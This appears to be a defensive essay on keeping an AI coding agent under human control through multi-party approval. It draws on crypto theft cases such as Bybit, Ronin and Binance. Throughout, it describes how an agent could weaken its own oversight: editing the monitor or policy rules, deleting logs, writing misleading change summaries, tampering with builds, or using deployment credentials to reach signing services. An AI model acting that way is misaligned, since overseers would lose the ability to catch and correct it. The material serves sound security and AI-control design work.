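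An ordinary act leaves the controls unchanged. If the agent releases faulty software, customers may suffer, but the log still records the release and the monitor can still raise an alarm. A control-changing act can remove the safeguard that would have caught the next mistake. Deleting logs counts as a control-changing act because it removes evidence needed for later decisions. The company might sort its acts as follows.

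| Act | Kind | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Run tests or read the test database | Ordinary | None beyond the policy engine's rules |
| Release software to customers | Ordinary | One person who neither wrote nor requested the change |
| Suspend the agent | Ordinary | Any one member of the security staff |
| Edit the monitor's code or the policy rules | Control-changing | Three of five approvers, none of them an author |
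| Delete or move logs, or shorten how long the company keeps them | Control-changing | Three of five approvers, with the log's administrator carrying it out |
| Restore a suspended agent | Control-changing | Three of five approvers, after reading why someone suspended it |
| Add or remove an approver, or change the threshold | Control-changing | Four of five, using separate keys kept offline |

Suspending the agent and restoring it are treated differently because people notice a needless suspension at once and it only wastes some work, while a needless restoration may go unnoticed until the agent does harm. Saltzer and Schroeder made the same point about defaults. A mechanism that wrongly refuses access produces complaints, while one that wrongly grants it can keep doing so during normal use. NIST also tells organizations to consider the risk of dual authorization when public safety requires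 an immediate response.

Some acts that change controls look like routine maintenance. If an engineer shortens the log's retention period from a year to a week, the storage system will delete 51 weeks of records without anyone issuing a delete command. Updating a software library inside the monitor changes the code that enforces the rules, even if nobody edits the monitor itself. A stricter rule can also weaken oversight, because reviewers may pay less attention to each alarm if the monitor raises ten times as many. Requiring strict approval for every edit is simpler than having engineers argue about whether each one loosens or tightens oversight. The approvers can prepare exceptions in advance. For example, they could sign a restrictive mode for the policy engine that any security employee may switch on but only three approvers together may switch off.

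The strict approval path needs its own queue and keys. If approvers handle control-changing requests in the same queue as a hundred routine releases, they will probably spend the same half-minute on each. If they use the same keys for both, those keys have to be online all day, and a thief who steals them can change the rules as well as release software. The path also cannot depend entirely on the component it protects. If only the policy engine checks whether three people have approved a new version of it, that check offers no protection once someone has replaced the engine.

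O'Hara's chain of questions still has to end somewhere. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish "self control", where a permission specifies who may change it, from "hierarchical control", where a higher permission governs it. If the company's approver list is self-controlled, someone who deceives three approvers once can have them replace the other two and lower the threshold, and never needs to deceive anyone again. Under hierarchical control, changing the list requires a different set of keys, which people use so rarely that any request for them attracts attention.

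Every such rule is harder to follow in an emergency. NIST allows for an audited override, limited to conditions and roles that the organization defines beforehand. The company's override should only be able to restore the last version that three people approved. That would repair a monitor that crashed at night without letting anyone introduce new code.

### Systems that already work this way

Google has for years used multi-party authorization on its own engineers, which means a second person must approve a sensitive action before it takes effect (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, 2020). This catches honest mistakes as well as misconduct, and it forces an outside attacker to compromise or fool a second employee. Adkins and colleagues prefer approval for one specific action to approval for broad access, because the approver can then tell what will happen.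 They also warn that a junior engineer may not feel free to refuse a senior one, and suggest that a security team review some approvals afterward.

After two engineers properly review a change, a third can still deploy a different program built on a laptop. Google guards against this with another system, Binary Authorization for Borg. Borg is the software that runs Google's programs across its data centres, and the system checks each program before Borg starts it. Depending on the service's policy, it confirms that a second engineer reviewed the source code and that an approved build system produced the program from that code. Engineers can bypass the check in an emergency, but this leaves a record for others to examine.

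The company needs the same link. Its three approvers sign a change to the monitor's source code, but the server runs a program built from that code. If the agent can alter the build, the server may run a program that doesn't match the code they approved.

The Update Framework, which grew out of work by Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (2010), is the closest published model for the approver list. It protects devices that download software updates, and it assumes that thieves will eventually steal some of the keys. It therefore divides authority among several roles:

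- The root role signs a file that lists the keys and the threshold for every role. Its holders keep their keys offline.
- The targets role signs the list of approved software files.
- The snapshot and timestamp roles sign statements about which lists are current. The timestamp key has to stay online because it signs new statements so often.

A thief who steals only the timestamp key can hide a new update from devices for a while but cannot make them install a malicious one. Replacing the root keys requires signatures from a quorum of the old keys and a quorum of the new ones, so devices can verify the change without trusting whoever delivered it. Sigstore, a project that helps open-source developers sign their software, has five root keyholders and requires three of them to sign.

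This division suits the company's needs. The agent's routine releases can use online keys, the approvers can sign new versions of the monitor with their own keys, and the offline root keys can stay in a safe until someone joins or leaves. But a harmful update with all the required signatures will still install.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act contains a two-person rule, but it covers only remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. An organization using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. The Act's recitals, which explain its intent, allow one of the two people to be the system's operator and suggest that automatic entries in the system's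 own logs may be enough to record the checks.

In the company's terms, the article governs an ordinary act, since it requires two people to confirm a match but not to approve a change to the matching software or its sensitivity. If an overseen system kept the only log of the two checks, the only record that people had checked the system would come from the system itself. The article is still a useful precedent for requiring two people to verify separately, rather than just click on the same screen.

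### Separation that existed only on paper

The Ronin theft of March 2022 shows that approval power can look well divided and still depend on one company. Ronin was a blockchain for the game *Axie Infinity*, and its bridge moved coins to and from Ethereum. Transfers were approved by nine computers called validators, each with its own key, and a withdrawal needed five signatures. Sky Mavis, the game's developer, ran four of the nine.

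According to Sky Mavis's account of the theft, the attackers took over its four validators and obtained a fifth signature. Sky Mavis had been overwhelmed by user traffic in November 2021 and had asked the Axie DAO, a separate community organization, for help. The DAO let Sky Mavis sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. Three months later the attackers used it to take 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a coin tied to the dollar, together worth more than $600 million. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hackers.

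Granting the permission was a control-changing act because it let one approver sign for another, but it must have looked like help with a busy server. NIST's controls for temporary accounts address this kind of leftover access by having the system disable the account automatically after a set period. The same rule would work for temporary permissions. Even before November, an intruder who controlled Sky Mavis needed only one outside signature. Sky Mavis later raised the threshold from five signatures to eight, so such an intruder would need at least four from outside.

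Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user tried and failed to withdraw 5,000 ether. Sky Mavis acknowledged that it had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. At the time of the theft, Ronin lacked both a second approver and an independent monitor, which protect against different failures.

Multichain, another bridge, used threshold signatures and spread the key shares across several servers. In July 2023, more than $125 million in coins left its addresses without explanation, and Multichain later shut down. After the transfers, the team said that Chinese police had taken away its chief executive, known as Zhaojun, in May and seized his computers, phones and hardware wallets. The servers holding the key shares ran under his personal cloud account, and the people who were supposed to operate them found that their access no longer worked. The team also said that, after the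 transfers, Zhaojun's sister moved some of the remaining coins to addresses she controlled to protect them.

This version comes from colleagues who had reason to distance themselves from the loss, and it does not establish who moved the money. If it is accurate, the number of servers did not matter, because one account could reach all the shares, and when its owner disappeared, everyone else lost control too. The company can test for this by asking who can reset the password on the cloud account where its approval service, log and backups run. If the answer is one administrator, or an agent working with that administrator's permissions, the company has the same problem as Multichain.

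### When the agent writes the code that enforces the rule

The company's agent may write the program that counts signatures, the tests for that program and the settings that determine which changes need approval. This is close to having a potential thief maintain the signing software, which neither bridge had done.

In 2024, international scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) build on this limit but point out that nobody has settled what makes such approval meaningful. They recommend that developers understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even when AI does most of the work. They also recommend that developers not rely on AI to assess safety evidence unless they have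 a compelling reason to trust it, and that the oversight withstand agents that try to subvert it. These recommendations came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants, so they represent expert agreement rather than tested results.

Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, a risk-management organization. OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9 percent of the company's internal coding traffic, but its reviews arrive roughly 30 minutes later, and at both OpenAI and Anthropic a warning can come after engineers have merged the code. This delay may be acceptable for an ordinary change that engineers can undo, but not for a change to the monitor itself, because the altered monitor would be running before the warning arrived.

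The researchers also found that human reviewers tend to accept the explanation an agent submits with its code. Over months, reviewers come to judge what is normal by the agent's own code and tests, so the agent's blind spots can end up in the tests meant to catch them. The company could have people write a small set of tests for the monitor and keep them where the agent cannot edit them. For each release, these tests would give the monitor examples of known misconduct and check that it still raises an alarm. They would not catch everything, but the agent's explanation could not influence the result.

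The analysis also found that public documents named a role that could approve a model's temporary use before an audit was complete, but no role that would withdraw that approval. The researchers worked only from public descriptions, so such a role may exist privately. Their method assumes that problems arise from people doing their best under pressure, and Help Net Security notes that this assumption fails if an agent is deliberately gaming its controls.

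The main objection to requiring human approval is that it slows work down. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI generates half of Google's new code. They acknowledge that oversight can reduce research productivity, and that automated researchers may produce more work needing review than people can handle. Companies may then skip oversight they could have carried out, because of the time or money it takes. Automation could also free researchers to do more oversight, but Chan and colleagues note that the researchers might use the time to advance capabilities instead.

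Separating ordinary acts from control-changing ones answers much of this objection for the company. Suppose it makes 100 releases and five control-changing edits a week, and each review takes half an hour. Assigning three reviewers to every release would take 150 hours, compared with 50 for one reviewer. Assigning three to the five control-changing edits adds only 7.5 hours. A developer whose main product is AI would have a harder time, because its staff may adjust monitors and permissions every day. At 50 such edits a week, the reviews would take 75 hours, or nearly two people's full working time.

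Delay can also make the company less safe, because a known hole in the monitor stays open while the third approver is unavailable. The restrictive mode that approvers sign in advance reduces this risk by letting one employee limit the agent at once while the repair waits for its signatures. The agent's work will slow down in the meantime. If managers respond by giving the agent a standing exemption, that decision also changes the controls and should need the same three signatures.

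## Making sure approvers see what they sign

Several approvers can each read a change to the monitor carefully and still approve a different one if their screens don't show what their keys are signing. Security engineers use the term blind signing for approving data whose effect the signer cannot read or check independently. On 21 February 2025, thieves exploited blind signing to steal about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, the largest cryptocurrency theft recorded until then.

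### The Bybit theft

Bybit kept a large store of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a wallet that was a smart contract, meaning a program on the blockchain. The contract released coins only when enough approvers had signed, three of six according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025). Safe, a wallet provider, supplied the contract. It also ran the web page where Bybit's staff prepared and approved transfers, and the server that passed each request from one signer to the next. The signers used small hardware devices with their own screens, made by Ledger, which kept the private keys off laptops.

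The thieves began at Safe. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), which reports Safe's own investigation, one of Safe's developers downloaded a supposed stock-investment simulator on 4 February, probably after being tricked. The download gave the thieves control of the developer's Mac, and they copied session tokens for Safe's cloud account. A server issues such a token after a user logs in with a password and a second factor, so anyone who copies the token needs neither. The developer was one of very few people at Safe with high-level access, and the thieves kept to the developer's usual schedule to avoid attention.

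On 19 February the attackers altered a script on Safe's web page. Sygnia, a security firm that Bybit had hired, found that the script acted only when a request came from Bybit's wallet or from one other address, which probably belonged to the attackers (The Block, *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*, 2025). The page worked normally for everyone else, so Safe could have tested it from an ordinary account and found nothing wrong.

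Two days later, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was at home in Singapore and had to approve a transfer with two other executives. Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes it as a routine movement of ether between accounts. Safe's page showed the expected address and amount. In *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) worked out from the altered page that when a signer approved the transfer, the script gave the hardware device a different message to sign, then put the original details back. Zhou signed last. The attackers emptied the wallet within 13 blocks, less than three minutes on Ethereum, and restored the clean script about two minutes after the malicious transaction. Half an hour after Zhou signed, the chief financial officer phoned to say that the ether was gone. The FBI attributed the theft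 to North Korea.

The message that the three executives signed changed the rules of Bybit's wallet without moving any coins. The wallet consisted of two contracts. One held the coins and the address of the other, which contained the rules, including the one about three signatures. The message made the wallet run outside code as if it were the wallet's own, which Ethereum programmers call a delegatecall. That code was named "transfer", like the ordinary function for moving tokens, but it only replaced the stored address with the address of a contract the attackers had written. The wallet then followed the attackers' rules, and they could empty it without anything more from Bybit. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* notes that the attackers had placed the "transfer" code and the replacement contract on the blockchain three days before the signing.

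The executives thought they were approving an ordinary act but signed a control-changing one, in the terms used for the company with the coding agent. Nobody forged a signature, and the investigators found no compromised keys. The attackers had to deceive three people, and they did so with a single web page.

### Where a check would have shown the difference

The executives' last chance to catch the altered transaction was the screen on the hardware device, because the device received the data they were actually signing. Zhou said in a livestream two hours after the theft that he had not verified the transaction on his Ledger before signing, according to CertiK. Checking may not have helped. Some devices show the separate fields of such a message, but others show only a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data, which a signer cannot check without another copy to compare it with.

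Bybit normally sent ether from this wallet directly to another of its own addresses. In the altered message, the recipient was an unfamiliar contract, the amount of ether was zero, and the field for the type of operation contained a 1 (delegatecall) instead of a 0. If the device had shown these fields, a signer could have caught the change by comparing them with a recipient and amount written down beforehand. A general sense of what such messages look like might not have been enough, because Bybit had deliberately approved a similar delegatecall on 14 January to move another kind of token. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the two versions were easy to confuse.

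A computer could have found the mismatch more reliably. Rivas and colleagues infer that Safe's server stored the harmless version of the transfer with a signature made for the malicious one. An automatic check of that signature against the stored transfer would have exposed the substitution after the first executive signed, when two more signatures were still needed. Safe added such a check after the theft. The check would not have stopped an attacker who also made the server store the malicious version and hid that version from the page's visitors.

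The contract at the end of the chain checked the three signatures against the message it received, and they matched. It had no record of what the executives had seen. Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service comparing each transaction with fixed policies might have prevented the theft, for example by refusing any message that replaces the wallet's rules. They also considered pinning, in which the browser refuses a script that differs from a known version, but this would have worked only if the attackers could not also alter the rest of the page.

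### Three thefts from the year before

Bybit's executives could have known about this kind of attack, because thieves had used it on other companies in 2024.

Radiant Capital ran a lending service on several blockchains and required three signatures from a pool of eleven people. Halborn's *The Radiant Capital Hack* notes that the large pool gave the attackers more people to target. The attackers impersonated a former contractor and sent malware in a Telegram message, this time infecting the signers' computers. On 16 October 2024 the signers saw legitimate transactions on the familiar Safe page while their devices received different ones. Transactions at Radiant sometimes failed for ordinary reasons, so signers who saw an error tried again, and each attempt could give the attackers another usable signature. The Block reported in its coverage of Bybit that those signatures authorized a transfer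 of ownership, which let the thieves replace the lending contracts.

The Indian exchange WazirX lost its coins on 18 July 2024, and it still disagrees with its wallet provider, Liminal, about whose systems failed. Liminal's *Update on WazirX Incident* describes a four-of-six quorum in which WazirX staff held five keys and Liminal held one. Liminal's key signed automatically once three people at WazirX had signed. In Liminal's account, the attackers collected what they needed over several attempts:

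1. A WazirX employee tried to send some GALA tokens. Liminal's platform received a signature for a different message, rejected it and displayed an error. By then the attackers had the signature.
2. A second employee tried the same transfer and got the same result.
3. A third employee approved a transfer of USDT, a coin tied to the dollar, that already had two valid signatures. The third signature was again for the malicious message. Liminal's key signed, and the transfer failed on the blockchain.
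4. The attackers submitted the malicious transaction with the three signatures they had collected. Liminal's key added the fourth.

Liminal blames three infected machines at WazirX. WazirX replied that Liminal's interface had shown something other than what the employees signed, according to ThePrint, and that Liminal's final verification should have stopped the transaction. Inc42's *Forensic Probe Reveals WazirX’s Systems & Laptops Not Compromised* reports that WazirX later said Mandiant, the Google security firm it had hired, had found no sign of compromise on the three laptops, although a detailed report was still to come. Liminal answered with a review by Grant Thornton, an auditor it had hired, that placed the origin outside Liminal's infrastructure.

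The Bybit case weakens part of Liminal's argument. Liminal argues that the employees' machines must have been infected because the altered data came from them. At Bybit, altered data also came from the signers' machines, but Sygnia traced the cause to a script those machines had loaded from the provider's website. Liminal's logs are therefore consistent with either explanation. Under both, Liminal is still responsible for what its own key signed. It acknowledges that the attackers filled the fields used for its policy check with legitimate details, so the check examined one description of the transaction while the key signed another. Both companies also had a warning they could have acted on. Two employees in a row had produced signatures that did not match their requests, and the platform treated this as a failed transaction to be retried.

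Much less is public about DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange that lost 4,502.9 bitcoin in May 2024. SecurityWeek's *FBI Blames North Korea for $308M Cryptocurrency Hack* (2024) reports that a fake recruiter on LinkedIn sent a malicious script, disguised as a job test, to an employee of Ginco, DMM's wallet software supplier. CPO Magazine's *US and Japanese Authorities Link $308 Million DMM Bitcoin Crypto Heist* reports that the attackers later manipulated a transaction request. The FBI believes a DMM employee had made the request legitimately. The FBI's statement does not describe what the approvers saw, so the case shows tampering with a request but is only weak evidence about blind signing.

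The losses for the 2024 cases in the table come from a joint statement by the US, Japanese and South Korean governments (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). The Bybit figure is CertiK's estimate.

| Case | Quorum | What signers saw | What they signed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMM Bitcoin, May 2024 | Not in the FBI's statement | Not in the FBI's statement | A transfer request that the attackers had manipulated | $308 million |
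| WazirX, July 2024 | 4 of 6, one key automatic | Ordinary GALA and USDT transfers | A transaction that gave the attackers control of the wallet | $235 million |
| Radiant Capital, October 2024 | 3 of 11 | Legitimate transactions on Safe's page | A transfer of ownership over the lending contracts | $50 million |
| Bybit, February 2025 | 3 of 6 | A routine transfer to another Bybit wallet | Replacement of the wallet's controlling code | $1.46 billion |

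### The argument over what went wrong

Two days after the Bybit theft, Barda, Ziakin and Vanunu (2025) of the security company Check Point wrote in *The Bybit Incident* that multisignature wallets no longer guarantee security if attackers can deceive or compromise the signers, and that companies should validate each transaction through several independent channels. The "no longer" is odd because no signature scheme ever offered that guarantee, though many custodians had behaved as if one did. Barda and colleagues were right that adding signers who all read the same page would have changed little.

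Others thought Bybit deserved more of the blame. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* argues that the company could have found the weakness beforehand by threat modelling, which means listing a system's parts, working out who can reach each one, and asking what they could do there. It lists four likely failures: ordinary workstations used for signing, a single interface for checking transactions, a wallet that permitted delegatecalls, and too little separation between the signing equipment and the corporate network. Trail of Bits sells threat modelling, and it acknowledges in a footnote that some of these points are guesses about Bybit's practices.

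The forensic findings support only some of that list. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits wrote in *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) that the attackers appeared to have infected several signers' devices. Sygnia later found no compromise of Bybit's infrastructure, as Bybit (2025) stressed in its own statement. A dedicated signing workstation would have loaded the same altered script if it opened the same page. The criticisms of the single interface and of the delegatecall are much stronger. So is the general argument for threat modelling, because the attacks on WazirX and Radiant, seven and four months earlier, had already shown what could go wrong.

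Rivas and colleagues at the security company NCC Group put more blame on needless complexity. Bybit only had to send ether and tokens from this wallet, yet it used a general-purpose contract that could run any code its signers approved. Zhou has accepted part of the criticism. According to Xataka On's *A Group of North Korean Hackers Pulled Off the Biggest Crypto Robbery*, Bybit had noticed several months earlier that Safe's software did not fit well with its other security systems, and Zhou told the New York Times that the company should have moved away from it.

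These accounts are compatible, but they call for different measures. If Check Point is right, the company with the coding agent needs a second way to look at each change. If NCC Group is right, the company should also reduce what a signature can authorize, so that approvers have less to check.

### Making the message readable

EIP-712 is an Ethereum standard for showing people what they sign. A wallet that might otherwise receive only a hash instead receives a list of named fields, such as a recipient and an amount. It shows these fields and computes the hash from them. Bybit's wallet used EIP-712, but this didn't prevent the theft.

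A Safe message has a field called "data" that can hold a command for another contract, packed into a long string of digits and letters. EIP-712 identifies this field as data but doesn't specify how to unpack it, so the approver can't read the command. The part that matters may be several layers down, because commands can contain other commands. Rivas and colleagues call for new standards that can handle this nesting.

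Clear signing, the opposite of blind signing, means that the device itself shows the full effect of a transaction in words the signer understands. Under ERC-7730, a proposed Ethereum standard, devices use files that describe a contract's functions in plain language. This shifts some trust to whoever writes and distributes the descriptions. It also doesn't help with a contract that nobody has documented, such as the one the Bybit attackers had written three days earlier. A device could refuse to sign when a description is missing, which would have stopped the Bybit transaction but would also block many legitimate ones.

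A narrower contract avoids the translation problem. If the wallet can only send ether or tokens, every message specifies a recipient, a currency and an amount, which a small screen can show in full. Trail of Bits similarly recommends disabling delegatecalls or making a signature valid only for one specified piece of code. These restrictions make the wallet less flexible, and custom code brings its own risks. In November 2017, a user accidentally destroyed code shared by many wallets made by the company Parity, making more than 500,000 ether permanently inaccessible. Safe's contract had at least had years of use and outside review.

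European banking law has dealt with a simpler version of the same problem since 2019. Under Delegated Regulation 2018/389, when a customer authorizes a remote electronic payment, the bank must use a code valid only for that payment's amount and payee. The regulation calls this dynamic linking. The bank must also make the customer aware of the amount and payee, and protect the displayed details from tampering at every stage.

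Bybit's signatures had the first of these properties, since each was valid for only one exact message, but the display was not protected. The rule suits payments because who gets the money and how much is nearly everything a customer cares about. A change to a monitor has no such short description, although the company can create one for common cases. Its approval service could accept requests to set the alarm threshold to a stated value or install a particular build of the monitor, and refuse requests to run an arbitrary script with administrator rights.

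### Checking on a second machine

An approver who can't read a message can still check whether it is the expected one. Trail of Bits recommends a small public script that computes the hash of a Safe transaction. The signer runs it on a separate, secure computer and compares the result with the hash on the hardware device. At Bybit, the hash of the intended transfer would have differed from the one on the device, and the signers would have known to stop.

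Signers have to compare the whole hash. A typical hash has 64 characters, each with 16 possible values, so an attacker has no realistic chance of finding a harmful message with the same hash as a harmless one. But people tend to check only the ends. If a signer compares only the first four and last four characters, an attacker needs about 16 to the power 8, or 4.3 billion, attempts on average to find a match, which one ordinary graphics card can easily make.

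Where the script gets its input is just as important. If the script downloads the transaction from the same server that supplies the signing page, and attackers have altered that copy, the two hashes will match even though both are wrong. Someone who knows what the transfer is for therefore has to enter or confirm the recipient and amount independently.

Simulation runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain and shows what would change, so a signer can see, without decoding anything, that it would change the wallet's controlling code. Radiant's signers simulated their transactions with a service called Tenderly and noticed nothing, because the simulation used the legitimate data on the screen rather than the data that went to the devices. Even a simulation of the right data shows only what happens under the conditions at the time, and code can behave differently a day later. A change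 to the company's monitor could pass every test and still contain a condition that switches off alarms days later.

### Whether people notice

All of these remedies except the automatic ones need a person to spot a discrepancy. AlZomai, AlFayyadh and colleagues tested how often people do in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization in Online Bank Security Systems* (2008). Participants used a simulated bank that sent a text message with the destination account number and a code to enter. In some transfers, the researchers changed the account number in the message, as if an attacker had redirected the money. Participants missed the change 21 percent of the time when at least five digits differed, and 61 percent of the time when only one did.

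The format of a comparison strongly affects how often people miss a mismatch. In *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?* (2017), Tan, Bauer and colleagues had 661 people compare fingerprints of cryptographic keys in eight formats, including strings of characters, words and pictures. A simulated attack succeeded 6 percent of the time with the best arrangement and 72 percent with the worst. The participants had little at stake and no training, so the company's approvers should do better. But the failure rates are high enough that a computer should make the comparison wherever possible, leaving people to judge whether the change is a good idea.

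Repetition makes people less careful. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of the permission requests it showed them. It also warned of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The figure alone does not prove inattention, since most of those requests were probably fine. But it doesn't rule it out either. If 70 of every 1,000 requests deserve refusal, a user who reads everything and refuses those 70 has the same approval rate as one who refuses 70 at random and stops only about five of the bad ones.

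Anthropic's data on how users' habits change with experience is also ambiguous. New users let Claude Code work without asking for permission in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. They may have found a better way to supervise than clicking through prompts. This approach works when an agent is editing a draft, because someone can step in and undo the damage, but it works badly for a change to the monitor, which may disable the warning that would have prompted someone to step in.

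Asking approvers less often is the more promising answer. Anthropic found that running Claude Code in a sandbox, with fixed limits on which files and network connections it could use, reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in internal use. The same reasoning supports keeping the company's five weekly control-changing requests separate from its hundred releases. Approvers who receive one request a day have time to compare it properly, and a mismatch will still surprise them.

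### Reading the change and rebuilding the program

Suppose the company's agent proposes a change to the monitor. It writes the code and a summary: "Reduces false alarms from the nightly backup." The approvers open a web page, read the summary and press a button, and their hardware keys sign. If they read nothing else, they are blind signing, even if the page is genuine and the summary is true. The change might also silence alarms from anything else that runs at night. The attackers at Bybit had to break into a supplier to control what the signers read, whereas the agent controls the summary because the company asked it to write one.

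The approval tool should therefore run on a machine the agent cannot administer, take the change directly from the code repository, and show which lines differ from the version now running. It should compute a hash of those exact lines and send it to the approvers' keys along with the request number and expiry date. The summary can still appear below the change, labelled as the agent's work. It would also help if approvers wrote down what they expect the change to affect before reading it, as a careful Bybit signer might have noted the recipient and amount.

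A mismatch at any step should stop the request and alert the security staff. WazirX's employees and Radiant's signers saw errors and tried again, and those retries gave the thieves signatures. An approver whose signature fails for no clear reason should assume that someone may now hold a valid signature on an unknown message.

Reading code takes time, so this works only for small changes. Cohen (2006), in *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, analysed reviews at the networking company Cisco and found that reviewers caught fewer defects when they read faster than about 500 lines an hour or reviewed more than about 400 lines at once. At that speed, an approver can read perhaps 250 lines in half an hour. The company running the agent could refuse larger changes to the monitor and require the agent to split them, but pieces that look harmless separately may do something harmful together, so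 at least one approver should look at the combined result.

Source code can also appear on screen in a different order from the one the computer reads. *Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2021) showed that invisible formatting characters, meant for mixing languages such as English and Arabic, can cause this. Several code-review tools now flag these characters. The company's tool should reject them, since a monitor's code has little need for them.

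A tampered build can mislead even approvers who have read every line of the source code. In 2020, attackers used malware on a build server at the software company SolarWinds to replace a source file while the program was being assembled, so the stored source code looked clean. Up to 18,000 customers installed the altered program.

A reproducible build makes this kind of tampering detectable. Developers remove everything that normally varies between builds, such as timestamps and the order in which the computer reads files, until the same source code and tools always produce the same program, bit for bit. Two people can then build it on separate machines and compare hashes. Volunteers who maintain Bitcoin's main software do this for each release, and several publish signed hashes of their builds.

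The company could build each new version of the monitor from the approved source on two servers with different administrators, neither of them the agent. If the two builds have the same hash, the approvers sign that hash together with the change, and the machine that runs the monitor accepts only a program with that hash. To alter the program unnoticed, the agent would have to tamper with both builds in the same way. It might still do that through something the builds share, such as a compiler, the tool that translates source code into machine instructions. A reproducible build also doesn't protect against a bad change in the source, because both servers will build it.

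Neither method works for the weights of the AI model that serves as the monitor. These are billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine most of the model's behavior. An approver can read the model's instructions and the code around it, but nobody can tell from reading the weights which misconduct the model would overlook. Retraining the model to check the result would be expensive and would rarely produce identical numbers. When the company replaces the model, its approvers can confirm that they are signing the same file their colleagues tested, but they have to rely on those tests to judge how the model will behave.

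## Securing the service that requests signatures

Careful approvers protect a key only if nothing can use it without them, and many signing keys have no human approver. A cryptocurrency exchange pays out withdrawals around the clock, so it lets programs hold the keys to its everyday funds and sign requests from another program, the signing service. On 29 October 2026, thieves gained use of a signing service at Binance, the world's largest exchange, and took about $6.34 billion. The next day, Binance's *Security Incident Update* reported no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked.

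### What a protected key leaves open

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores a private key and does the signing itself, so an attacker who takes over the server connected to it cannot copy the key. Threshold signing gives similar protection by splitting the key across several machines. Both make the key hard to steal, but a program still has to request signatures, and the module or the signers accept any request that arrives over a permitted connection with the right credentials. Whoever controls that program can obtain genuine signatures for as long as the access lasts.

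The company with the coding agent might keep its release key in such a module. Its release server sends each new version to the module, and customers' computers install only signed versions. If the agent can change the program on the release server, it can get the module to sign harmful software without obtaining the key. The module's own record would show a normal request from the release server.

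Syed and colleagues review the defences that a custodian might expect to help. A digital identity lets the signer identify the requesting program, but a program keeps its identity after an intruder takes it over. Remote attestation, in which a machine produces signed evidence of the software it is running, can expose an unapproved program but cannot show that a customer asked for a payment. The blockchain checks only that the signature is valid. An intrusion detector may raise the alarm after the signature has been released, when anyone who has it can use it.

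Adding signers doesn't help if they are all programs that sign whatever the same service sends them, because an intruder in that service can get all of their signatures as easily as one.

### How the thieves reached Binance's signing service

Binance (2026) published its initial findings on 3 November and traced the attack to June. An engineer on the team that runs its wallets had searched the web for a way to install an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then, the attackers had learned what the engineer's job was and who else worked on the wallets.

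In September, someone claiming to be a project director approached a second engineer through a genuine recruitment site, where the engineer's profile mentioned Binance. A supposed personnel officer held a live video interview and shared a social media account full of personal photos to build trust. Someone posing as the chief executive of an invented company ran the next round. According to Muncaster's *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (2026), the engineer then downloaded an assignment onto a work computer, where it ran malicious code that the security software did not detect.

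On 20 October, the attackers used this computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet engineers' computers. One belonged to the engineer from June and now held a token for deploying containers, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run. On 29 October, the attackers logged on to the other engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials to deploy a container, and started a script that sent requests to the signing service.

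If one employee's computer can affect two others through a tool, that tool is a shared dependency. Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool, its access controls and the affected wallet system. The company had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks during 2026, so its staff knew about the danger.

The deployment token matters most for the company with the coding agent. The thieves needed two deceptions and about four months before they could start a program near the signing service. An agent that deploys software may be able to do this from its first day. The company should therefore run its signing and approval services on servers that the agent's deployment credentials do not cover.

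### From the first transfer to the last

*How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) reconstructs the theft from public blockchain records. The table combines that reconstruction with times from Binance and Muncaster.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:15–19:56 | The attackers use a wallet engineer's computer to deploy the container |
| 20:05–20:09 | Five wallets send 233.46 million XRP to the attackers |
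| 20:20 | The attackers submit fifty signed authorizations for Binance's largest Ethereum wallet, and one takes effect |
| 20:24 | A single transaction takes about $2.53 billion from that wallet |
| 21:29 | Binance posts that user funds are safe |
| 23:56 | The last unauthorized transfer, of 2,961.9 ether, becomes final |
| 00:10 | Binance cancels the attackers' authorization |

No customer had requested the first transfers, which were otherwise ordinary payments. Besides the XRP, Binance's wallets sent 18,270 bitcoin and large amounts of several other currencies.

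The largest Ethereum wallet held 64 different assets, so emptying it by ordinary payments would have taken 64 signatures. The attackers instead used EIP-7702, a feature Ethereum introduced in May 2025. It lets a wallet sign an authorization to follow a program's rules from then on, for example to combine ten payments into one. An authorization works only if it includes the number of the wallet's next transaction. This wallet was constantly paying customers, so that number kept changing. The attackers therefore obtained fifty authorizations with consecutive numbers, and one of them matched. Less than four minutes later, their program emptied the wallet.

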